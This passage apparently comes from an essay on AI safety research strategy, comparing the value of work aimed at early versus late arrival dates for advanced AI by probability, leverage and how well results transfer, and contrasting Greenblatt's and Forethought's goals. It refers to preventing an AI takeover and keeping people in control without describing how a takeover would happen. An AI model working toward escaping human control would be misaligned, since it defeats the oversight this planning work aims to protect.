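How well work aimed at one arrival date transfers to another can matter as much as probability or leverage. With Ord's probability and equal leverage, the early date has a quarter of the weight of the late ones. But if early-date work keeps 80 per cent of its usefulness later and late-date work keeps 30 per cent earlier, the two are almost equally valuable. If the early date also has three times the leverage, early-date work is clearly better. Past research offers some evidence on transfer. For instance, training with human feedback stayed useful as models improved.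 But people are more likely to remember methods that lasted, so a fair test would have to trace all the research from a given year, including the failures.

Greenblatt and Forethought differ mainly about goals. Both would have an experienced researcher who wants to prevent a takeover work on early arrival dates. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the argument that much of the field should instead try to improve the future beyond survival, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doubts both claims but is very unsure. If leverage for that goal doubles after 2036 and halves before 2029, Greenblatt's own shares of decision importance become about 6, 19, 15 and 60 per cent. A person with that goal could accept the most alarming forecast of November 2026 and still have a reason to spend some of the next two years on work for the 2040s, provided someone else is working to keep people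 in control until then.
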